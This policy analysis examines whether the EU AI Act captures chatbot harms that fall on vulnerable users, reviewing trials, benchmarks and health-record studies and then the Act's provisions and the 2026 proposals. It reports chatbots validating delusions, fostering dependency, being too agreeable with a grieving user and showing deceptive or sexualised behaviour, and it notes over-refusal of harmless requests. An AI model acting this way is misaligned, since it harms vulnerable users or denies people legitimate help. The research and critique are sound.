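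Gas safety in Britain shows how a regulator can respond when the average risk is low but some people are still in danger. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged across the population, was 1 in 1,510,000, below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks on their heating systems, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE gave public concern about these cases more weight than the average, taking enforcement action where appropriate and publicising the need for annual checks on gas appliances.

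Assessing every exposed person separately would be too expensive, so HSE usually works with hypothetical people. For a nuclear site, these might include a child who never leaves the nearest house and someone who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as anyone plausibly would. HSE likewise tells its staff to judge individual risk from major hazards for the hypothetical people at greatest risk, and to consider the risk to society as well (*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*).

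A regulator could do the same for a companion chatbot before launch by describing a 14-year-old who talks to it every night and tells it things he tells nobody else. The regulator would still need evidence of how dangerous the chatbot is for someone like him. If the regulator set the tier by his risk alone, it would over-classify the commuter's use.

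## Evidence that the same AI system harms some users more than others

Researchers have looked for user-dependent harm from chatbots in three main ways. Some rate a chatbot's advice for different kinds of people, which can show who would be in more danger if they followed it. Others search health records or question users to see whether chatbot use and harm occur together, although people who are already getting worse may use chatbots more. Others run randomised trials, the best method for showing cause. Because chance decides who uses a chatbot, the chatbot probably explains any later difference between the groups. To show that the harm depends on the user, a trial must also find that the chatbot affects some participants more than others.

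### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested whether the same answer could be safe for one person and unsafe for another. They asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about health and money on eight themes, including debt, buying a home, weight loss and substance use. To make the questions realistic, the researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts and had language models pick out the requests for advice and turn them into general questions. The researchers then chose six questions per theme, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. None of the questions included details about the person asking.

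People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each theme. Each profile covered 14 facts, including the client's age, income, debts, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded one another, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to help them. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level in each theme.

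OpenAI's o3 model acted as the judge. It scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), after considering how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how well the answer guarded against it. The judge scored the answers once without a profile and once for a particular client. The models giving the advice did not see the profiles. The average scores were roughly as follows:

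| Client's vulnerability | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile, health advice | Judge with the profile, financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the rating of the same advice fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The score given without a user profile was about right for the least vulnerable clients and, if anything, slightly too low. A regulator who relied on that score would make much the same mistake as one who relied on the average risk across all users.

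Real users often explain their situation, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they were to mention them. With the extra facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile.

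The two rankings were so similar that the researchers' choice between them made no significant difference. On average, 4.5 of the top five facts for health and 3.75 of the top five for finance appeared in both. Users therefore seem to know what an adviser needs to know, at least when a researcher asks them, but they may type something different when they use the system on their own.

The study's main weakness is its judge, o3, which scored every answer. Kempermann and colleagues refined o3's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, but they did not check its scores against those of doctors or financial advisers on any large scale. They take the similar results across three models and two fields as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same pattern would have appeared each time if o3 tended to mark down any advice given to a poor or sick client.

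The instructions may also have made the drop larger. When the judge had a profile, it had to explain how the client's finances, health, education and social support each affected the risk. It then followed scoring rules with sharp thresholds. For example, if it rated the likelihood of harm at 5 instead of 4, the rules generally called for an overall score of 2 or 3. The professionals had also deliberately given the highly vulnerable clients many problems, so some drop was likely almost regardless of what the chatbots advised. The researchers are more confident about the direction of the difference than its exact size.

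The study can't show that anyone was harmed, because nobody in it followed the advice. Each test also had only one question and one answer, whereas a good adviser might have asked about the client's circumstances first. The results do support the narrower claim that general advice can look safe while leaving out what a vulnerable person most needs to know.

### Chatbots that know who is asking

A chatbot may still give dangerous help after learning about a user's vulnerability. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a test that gives a model a user's profile together with a request. It contains 157 profiles, 1,507 requests that are dangerous for the person making them, and 429 that are not. For example, most people can safely ask how much of the sleeping drug zolpidem would be dangerous, but the answer might endanger someone with depression. For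 the dangerous requests, a model passes only if it refuses.

The 18 models in this early study refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-4o mini refused only 7.4% of the dangerous ones. Three of the 18 were Llama Guard models, which are designed to classify harmful content, not to hold conversations. Without them, the average would be about 21%.

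Counting only a refusal as safe is a questionable standard. In one example, a person with depression asks a shopping assistant to buy the ingredients for a margarita, and the assistant is supposed to refuse. Many adults with depression would find the refusal insulting, and it would do little to protect those who could walk to a shop. Some of the profiles also describe people with criminal convictions, such as an arsonist who asks how to start a fire quickly, and these test for misuse more than for vulnerability. The 18.6% shows that the models seldom changed their behaviour in response to a profile, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would have harmed anyone.

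All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *CASTLE* (2026), a later benchmark, covers advice to students. Models gave safer answers the more they knew about the student, but some risk remained even with a full profile. The researchers also checked their model judges against human raters, which Kempermann and colleagues had not done on a large scale. Scores from the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.83 with the human average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This makes using models as judges more credible in general, but it does not validate o3 or the instructions it followed.

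*CAREBench* (2026) tests newer models on risks to children, including early warning signs that appear within a relationship. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first and GPT-5.4 fifth. On an older test, Safe-Child-LLM, which mainly checks whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, GPT-5.4 ranked second and Claude Opus 4.6 third. A model can apparently be good at refusing dangerous requests and still miss signs that a child is in danger. A provider could therefore make its product look safer by choosing the test on which it ranks higher. The rankings don't show how often even the best model fails.

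Some harms may not show up in any single answer, so researchers have to study people to find them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others lose sleep, withdraw from people or use the chatbot compulsively, even though no individual reply looks unsafe.

### Trials that compare users

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships.

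The researchers also tested whether vulnerable people were more affected. They used an algorithm to divide the 78 remaining Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, social health and neuroticism. The more vulnerable group did not report significantly larger effects on their social lives. The p-value was 0.40, so if the groups were really the same, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time.

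This is weak evidence against the idea that vulnerable people react more strongly to companion chatbots. With groups of 31 and 47, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The trial was also far too small and short to detect rare, severe harm. If each of the 31 vulnerable people had a 1 in 200 chance of serious harm in a year, as in the invented case earlier, the chance of seeing any such harm in 21 days would be less than 1%.

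The comparison also did not separate harm from benefit. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social life, and the researchers compared how far these ratings were from neutral, in either direction. Someone who found Replika very harmful therefore got the same score as someone who found it very helpful. If vulnerable users had mostly been harmed and the others had mostly benefited, the comparison could still have found no difference.

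Other differences between users did seem to matter. The more people wanted company at the start, the more humanlike they tended to find Replika, and those who found it more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, generally for the better. Loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike people found it. A provider that looked only for lonely users might therefore miss some of the people its chatbot influences most. But the trial did not randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so it can't show that this perception caused the effects.

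The results on habit also weigh against fears of rapid dependence. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who responded had kept using the app, compared with 40 of the 65 people in the word-game group who had kept playing. But researchers paid these participants to use a companion, and people who seek one out on their own may become attached more easily.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, people became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. Everyone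 in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. Since participants decided how long to talk, their loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for changes in their lives during the month that could have made them both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about much heavier use, such as a widow talking to an AI companion most of the night.

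Participants with a strong tendency to become attached to others, and those who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the trial than others who had started out equally lonely. Those who had previously used companion chatbots became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. These associations were modest. For attachment, the regression coefficient was 0.11, with loneliness measured on a scale from 1 to 4. Fang and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and say that establishing cause would require further controlled experiments.

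The conversation topics give better evidence of a causal difference between users, because the researchers assigned them at random. Some participants scored high early in the trial for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life. Impersonal topics left these people with more problematic use than open-ended conversation did, and personal topics left them with less. A legislator might have expected personal topics to lead to more problematic use than impersonal ones, since personal conversations are closer to what a companion chatbot offers.

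Even this result needs some caution. The researchers first measured problematic use after participants had been talking to ChatGPT for a week, so the early scores may already have reflected its influence. The trial suggests that the effects of a kind of conversation depend on the user, but because it only compared kinds of conversation with each other, it is not evidence that ChatGPT harms vulnerable people more than having no chatbot would.

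### Psychiatric patients' records

Health records can cover far more people than a trial, so they are more useful for finding rare harms. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in notes from September 2022 to June 2025, and found mentions in the records of 126 patients. For 38 of them, two researchers agreed that chatbot use might have made the patient's mental health worse. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

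The 38 patients are about 1 in 1,400 of those in the search, but this is not an estimate of the risk. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. The search also included patients who may never have used one. But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. A man who was already developing a delusion may have built ChatGPT into it, and his clinical notes cannot show what would have happened without it.

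Everyone in the Danish search was a psychiatric patient, so the study could not compare them with healthy users. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led it, nevertheless thinks enough is known to warn people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder that chatbots are risky for them. He argues that chatbots tend to validate what users believe, which is especially dangerous when a belief is delusional. This explanation is plausible and may justify a warning, which would do little harm if he were wrong. A rule restricting access would need better evidence, because it would do patients more harm if he were wrong.

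In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports on another review of health records, in which researchers at a large medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of these cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis, which suggests that they may be most at risk.

That percentage alone does not show that first-episode patients face a higher risk. Their rate would be about six times that of the other patients if they made up 20% of the patients under comparison, but the same if they made up 61%. First-episode patients may also use chatbots more, perhaps because they tend to be younger. If their risk is higher, a list of existing diagnoses would miss many of the people in most danger.

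Reports on individual patients give more detail but do not establish cause. Clinicians have described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed severe mania and delusions during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors in a patient's deterioration, not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

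### How many users show signs of crisis

A provider can see far more conversations than any hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. It also gives the share of replies that met the company's standards on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind, before and after an update to GPT-5:

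| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Acceptable replies before the update | Acceptable replies after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

For every million weekly users, these shares amount to about 700 people with possible psychosis or mania, 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning and 1,500 who may be too attached, with some overlap. The figures describe one week, so more people would probably show such signs over a year. Signs this rare are also hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would flag 1,000 people per million even if nobody had psychosis or mania, which is more than the 700 or so that OpenAI estimates. OpenAI warns that small changes in its methods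 could alter the results considerably.

The shares measure how many people in possible trouble use ChatGPT, not how many people it harms. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have made the plan weeks earlier, and the conversation could help or endanger them. Emotional attachment is somewhat different because ChatGPT is by definition part of the problem, but OpenAI has not shown how many attached users would be happier or have more friends without it.

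The test results do not measure the rate of harm either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests of emotional reliance and mental health around cases its models were getting wrong, so the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since mental health clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

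ChatGPT had the same general purpose before and after the update, but its replies to people with possible psychosis or mania became much better by OpenAI's standards. If better replies reduce harm, an update can greatly change the risk to one subgroup without creating grounds to reclassify the system under a law that uses fixed tiers.

### Vulnerable users who benefit

Some vulnerable people may be better off with a chatbot. In the Danish records, 32 patients seemed to use one constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely, compared with 38 whom chatbots may have harmed. Here too, the cause is uncertain, since a patient who used ChatGPT for company and felt better might have recovered anyway.

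There is more systematic research on chatbots designed to provide therapy, enough that *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reviews earlier systematic reviews and meta-analyses instead of individual trials. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* says that studies suggest chatbots can improve common mental illnesses, but that there is little information about the quality and safety of available products.

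Much of this research may not apply to companion chatbots, because researchers have mostly used rule-based therapy chatbots, which give scripted replies. A generative chatbot can respond more flexibly to someone in distress, but it can also make up new reasons for a user to believe that his neighbours are spying on him. A scripted chatbot can't do that, though it may be repetitive or unhelpful. Østergaard is not impressed by the trials of therapy chatbots so far. He wants researchers to test these chatbots as rigorously as any other treatment, and he doubts that they should replace trained therapists.

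An AI system may also help and harm the same person at once. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on companion chatbot users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had higher scores for problematic use. A widow might sleep better because she can talk to a chatbot, but also stop seeing her friends. A regulator who counted only her dependence, or a trial that measured only loneliness, would miss part of the chatbot's effect on her.

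Benefits also affect how a regulator should define a subgroup. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with mental illnesses, suppose a chatbot relieves depression in 50 and worsens psychosis in five. Across the whole group, ten people benefit for each one harmed. But if only 20 of them have psychosis, the chatbot makes a quarter of those 20 worse. This is why a trial of people with mild depression cannot establish that a chatbot is safe for someone with psychosis. For the same reason, the Danish cases are a poor reason to keep chatbots from people with mild depression.

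## Whether the EU AI Act misses user-dependent harm

An ordinary companion chatbot stays outside the AI Act's high-risk tier whoever uses it, but four of the Act's provisions do depend on a person's age, health or circumstances:

| Provision | What triggers it | Who must act | Does it reach a chatbot outside the high-risk tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b): ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | A system exploits certain vulnerabilities and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Providers, and organisations that use the system | Yes |
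| Article 7(2): criteria for adding high-risk uses | The Commission considers adding a use case to Annex III | The Commission | Only if the use belongs to one of Annex III's eight areas |
| Article 9(9): risk management for minors and vulnerable groups | The system is already high-risk | The provider | No |
| Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | A public body, or one of a few kinds of private firm, is about to use a system listed in Annex III | The organisation using the system | No |

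### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour. The provider need not have intended this, since the provision refers to a system's "objective, or the effect" and not to its intended purpose, as noted in the Future of Life Institute's guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The ban can therefore apply to a general-purpose assistant as well as a therapy app. In one example from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, a therapy chatbot exploits its users' intellectual disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

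In *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act*, the Estonian lawyer Saar applies the Act to Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Saar doubts that the service clearly falls under the ban, because nobody explicitly designed it to exploit vulnerable people. Her reading gives too little weight to the word "effect", although a court might still decide that a chatbot which agrees with everyone does not exploit anyone in particular. Her stronger objection is that the harm may build up over months, so neither the provider nor an authority may be able to recognise a prohibited system when it goes on sale.

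The ban also leaves out many vulnerable people. DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, and BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, conclude from the Commission's guidelines that the ban does not cover vulnerability caused by loneliness or grief. The 14-year-old boy qualifies because of his age, but the widow's bereavement does not qualify her. The woman in the first week of a manic episode might qualify if her illness counts as a disability, though the clinic warns that temporary conditions may not count. A man who becomes dependent on a chatbot after moving to a strange city probably does not qualify.

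The clinic suggests in its summary that the "significant harm" condition often excludes psychological harm. It is more careful in its legal analysis, where it accepts that such harm can count if it is serious enough. In the guidelines' examples, a companion chatbot is likely to cross the threshold if it creates a dependency that could end in self-harm or violence. The clinic objects that the threshold permits manipulation that causes less harm. But a ban forces the provider to change or withdraw the product for everybody. That is a good reason to keep the threshold high, and it makes a ban a poor remedy for moderate harm to a small group.

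### Rules that depend on the high-risk list

Several criteria in Article 7(2) suit user-dependent harm well. Besides disproportionate effects on a particular group, the Commission must consider whether the people at risk are in a vulnerable position because of their age, knowledge or circumstances. It must also consider harm that has already occurred, how easily people can reverse it, and how well other EU law protects them.

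The wording on vulnerability fits a chatbot less well because it concerns a person's position in relation to the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A benefits office is a deployer with obvious power over the claimants it assesses. When the widow opens an app at home, the only organisation involved may be the provider. The criteria also don't protect her by themselves, because they only guide the Commission's decisions on what to add to Annex III.

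Article 9(9) comes closer to protecting the boy. It requires providers to consider, as part of risk management, whether their system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and providers need only consider the impact in view of the system's intended purpose.

Article 27 requires something like a subgroup analysis. Before an organisation first uses a system, it must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk in life and health insurance.

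Even a high-risk chatbot might not trigger both duties. A companion chatbot that reads the user's mood from her face is high-risk because it uses emotion recognition, so its provider would have to consider minors under Article 9(9). Article 27 would require an impact assessment if a public hospital offered the chatbot to patients, but not if a private company offered it directly to consumers. If the chatbot were high-risk only because it was a medical device, even the hospital would not need an assessment, because Article 27 does not cover systems classified as high-risk through product law.

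### The review of May 2026

Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the prohibited practices and the use cases in Annex III need amending. The Commission published the first result, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), on 20 May 2026.

Many member states told the Commission they saw no need to amend Annex III yet, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the guidelines were not ready. One member state asked whether self-help chatbots should be high-risk when medical device law does not cover them. Providers present these chatbots as wellbeing tools, but the chatbots' emotional guidance could damage a user's mental health. In a public consultation that drew 547 responses, respondents raised similar concerns about AI companions. About a fifth wanted to add to Annex III in some way.

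The Commission answered that the strict requirements of device law already apply to any chatbot that meets the definition of a medical device. It said the bans in Article 5 may cover the most harmful of the other chatbots. Most of the rest fit none of the listed use cases, but those with emotion recognition do. The Commission added that the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine may reduce some of the risks. For AI companions, it also pointed to data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It chose to monitor these chatbots and see how the existing rules work in practice before considering any amendment.

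Most self-help chatbots are not classified as high-risk now because they fit no listed use case, but the member state had asked whether they should be. For AI systems that people use to teach themselves, the Commission did compare the risks, and concluded that in most cases they were lower than those of systems already in Annex III. It made no such comparison for self-help or companion chatbots, so its review does not establish that these chatbots are low-risk.

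The decision to wait for evidence also has a weakness. The European Commission expects to learn more once the high-risk duties apply, but most companion chatbots will be outside the high-risk tier. Their providers will not be subject to that tier's duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents, so most of the evidence will have to come from elsewhere. The review's own evidence was also fairly old, since the consultation closed ten months before publication.

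The next annual assessment is due in 2026, but the Commission had not published it by early December. Its guidelines on high-risk classification were also still in draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The final guidelines may settle some borderline cases, but they cannot add to Annex III. The draft requires providers to describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The provider of a companion chatbot can meet this requirement by stating that the product offers companionship to adults, and the product will stay outside the high-risk tier.

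### Why the Commission cannot act alone

The Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, a measure that changes parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. But it can add use cases only within the eight existing areas, which are:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
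- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Emotional companionship does not obviously belong to any of these areas. The closest may be essential services, and the Commission could try to argue that emotional support is one. But the uses now listed there all involve decisions about people, such as who should receive benefits or credit and which emergency caller needs help first.

The Commission therefore could not make companion chatbots high-risk by delegated act unless they belonged to one of the eight areas, even if a study established that they endanger 14-year-olds more than recruitment software endangers job applicants.

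Adding an area requires a legislative proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028, but it cannot add one itself. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, although the amendments of July 2026 took only about eight months.

The Commission can propose a new area before 2028. The May review also identified a possible gap in Article 5 concerning AI-generated sexual images of real people, and the legislature closed it through the July 2026 amendments, which were already under negotiation. The Commission cannot make companion chatbots high-risk by itself because of the limit on delegated acts, but that limit does not explain why it has not asked the legislature to do so.

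Saar wants Annex III to include a category for AI that providers build to engage with people and strongly affect how they think or feel. This would probably require a new area in the annex. The category would also move the commuter's chatbot into the high-risk tier along with the boy's, and it might leave out a general-purpose assistant that nobody designed to influence emotions.

### Tests with three invented users

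SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also tested how companion products treat vulnerable users. For six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026, testers posed as three invented people in unscripted conversations of about half an hour each. "Mark" wanted something like a girlfriend and used Replika. "Maya" asked Character.AI for advice about her mental health and violence in a relationship. "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's chatbot, My AI.

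The testers also tried to get past the products' age limits. Replika, which is for adults, blocked the email address of a tester who gave a lower age. Character.AI had a minimum age of 16 and My AI of 13. Both rejected a tester who gave too low an age but then accepted the same email address with a higher one, although Character.AI required an extra step first. When testers suggested during a conversation that they were younger than they had declared, Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18, while the other two chatbots continued the conversation.

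Replika had strong safeguards, but the testers thought its design encouraged dependency. They criticised Character.AI for deception and sexualised content. My AI limited some features for young people, though the testers still had concerns about it.

These tests cannot show that vulnerable people fare worse than others. Each invented user tried only one product, and the testers did not include anyone like the commuter for comparison. Chatbots also change often and may give different answers to the same question, as the testers acknowledge. The results on age limits are more useful because they depend less on judgement. A provider can exclude the boy from its intended purpose by setting a minimum age, but still let him in when he changes his date of birth.

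The clinic found no public figures for how many people in the EU use Replika or Character.AI. Snapchat's owner reports 94.7 million monthly users in the EU, but not how many of them talk to My AI. Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider how widely people use a system, so the Commission would need better data even if it could add companion chatbots to Annex III.

### When a general-purpose assistant becomes a companion

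Suppose the widow has no companion app, but started using a general-purpose assistant to write to the pension office and now talks to it about her husband most of the night. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, describe such assistants as one of four kinds of AI companion, along with companion apps, wellness apps and medical devices. A system can move from one kind to another as people find new uses for it. This makes the assistant a good test of the Commission's claim that other EU law covers the worst cases.

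Medical device law probably doesn't cover the assistant. When it is unclear whether a product is medical, the EU's Court of Justice gives decisive weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. As artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, a device can also have non-medical purposes, and a manufacturer's advertising counts as evidence of its intentions. An assistant might therefore count as a device if its provider advertised it as a treatment for depression, but not if it is offered for general purposes, even if someone uses it in healthcare.

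Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to look at what a system does, because providers can avoid medical device law by calling a quasi-therapeutic product a companion. This would work well for an app that delivers a course of therapy under another name, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. It could help the widow only if her use made the assistant a medical device, and the provider might then have to produce clinical evidence for a product that most people use for letters and homework.

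The Digital Services Act restricts manipulative design, requires protections for minors, and makes the largest platforms assess systemic risks. But it defines an online platform as a service that stores information from users and disseminates it to the public, and the widow's conversations are private. Gennari and Palmieri accept that AI companions may not always fit the law's categories. My AI fits them more easily because it is part of a social network. The widow's protection under the Digital Services Act might therefore depend on which company's app she used.

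In May 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for processing personal data, for an inadequate privacy policy and for insufficient age checks. Better age checks could protect the boy. For the widow, data protection law mainly limits how the company uses what she tells the assistant, and has much less bearing on the assistant's replies.

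Consumer law takes account of differences between users. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts usually judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer. If the practice targets a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, they consider its effect on an average member of that group. The same sales message may therefore be fair to an adult and unfair to a child. But the directive is about commercial decisions. It might stop a provider from using a widow's grief to sell her a subscription, but it would be much harder to apply to an assistant that agrees with her that her sister never cared about her.

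The assistant's provider must also tell the widow that she is talking to a machine. The Commission's guidelines say that users who are distressed or at risk of becoming attached may need repeated reminders. These could help someone who is confused about what the assistant is, but the widow may know that it is software and still prefer it to her friends.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are more relevant, although the Commission did not mention them when it discussed chatbots in the May review. Providers of models with systemic risk, generally the most powerful ones, must identify, assess and mitigate that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this may include risks to public mental health. These providers must also report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health if their model led to it or is reasonably likely to have done so. These duties apply whatever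 the widow uses the assistant for. But a provider that looks for harm to society as a whole can overlook a small group, as can a regulator that relies on an average. A companion app built on a less powerful model may not be subject to these duties.

Under the draft classification guidelines, the assistant might become high-risk if its provider did not rule out its use in recruitment. The provider would then have to consider minors and other vulnerable groups under Article 9(9). But because that duty refers to the system's intended purpose, the provider might consider vulnerable job applicants and not bereaved users. The provider could also avoid the duty by consistently ruling out use in recruitment.

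The Commission's answer is fairly convincing for the worst products. Device law covers an app that its provider sells as a treatment for depression, and the ban in Article 5 can apply to one that manipulates children into harming themselves. The answer is much less convincing for an assistant that is too agreeable with a grieving adult. The other laws help the boy somewhat, since several give minors extra protection, but they do little for adults whose vulnerability is temporary or begins with their use of the product.

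A defender of the Act could reply that grieving adults should be free to choose their own companions. That is a respectable argument for leaving the assistant alone, but the Commission relied instead on the protection that existing law provides.

### Two proposals from autumn 2026

The European Commission has since proposed to change some of that law. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, aims to protect minors from risky AI systems as well as online services. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors. This would help the boy but not the widow, because the restriction would apply only to minors.

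The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, could help them both. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) traces the proposal to a 2024 evaluation, which found that EU consumer law was becoming less effective against addictive design and personalisation. The Commission therefore already knew about these weaknesses when its May review cited the existing directive as one of the laws that may cover addictive AI.

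The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Besides disability, age and credulity, it refers to "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement could meet this description, but the AI Act's ban does not appear to cover it. The proposal would also prohibit deceptive or manipulative design in any trader's online interface, even if the trader does not run a platform. A chatbot's interface would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether its replies would count as design.

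The draft is weaker where its protection depends on a company knowing who is vulnerable. It would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more personal data to find out. This protects privacy, but it would also let a company lawfully remain ignorant of the widow's situation.

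Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new rules on manipulative design but argues that the proposal still leaves too much to users. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigned for stronger protections. Her criticism seems fair for addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to let people turn these off. If a chatbot had a similar setting, the widow would have to decide that her nightly conversations were a problem before she would use it.

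Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

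## What medical device reclassification shows

In its May 2026 review, the European Commission decided to monitor self-help and companion chatbots before considering any change to their tier. Medical device regulators have often had to decide whether to move a product to another class, and sometimes whether its class should depend on the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put one psychiatric device in both class II and the stricter class III, which generally requires premarket approval.

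### One machine in two classes

In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors pass an electric current through an anaesthetised patient's brain to cause a seizure, usually to treat severe depression. ECT machines were already on sale in 1976, when Congress passed the law that created the device classes. The FDA placed ECT machines in class III in 1979.

ECT machines spent 39 years in class III, the strictest class, without having to meet its main requirement, premarket approval. A class III device that was on sale before the 1976 law needs this approval only once the FDA formally calls for it, and the same is true of later devices that are substantially equivalent. The FDA did not call for it for ECT machines until 2018.

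According to the FDA's *Neurological Devices; Reclassification of Electroconvulsive Therapy Devices* (2018), the agency asked for evidence on the devices in 2009 and met with outside experts in January 2011. The experts split evenly over whether to move ECT to class II for catatonia, a condition in which patients may stop speaking or moving. Most wanted to keep it in class III for schizophrenia and mania.

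In December 2015 the FDA proposed to move ECT devices to class II for severe depressive episodes in patients aged 18 and over, if other treatments had failed or the patient needed a rapid response. Manufacturers would need premarket approval to market them for catatonia, schizophrenia, mania and two related disorders. The FDA received more than 3,400 comments and also considered over 400 scientific articles that people had cited or attached in this and earlier consultations.

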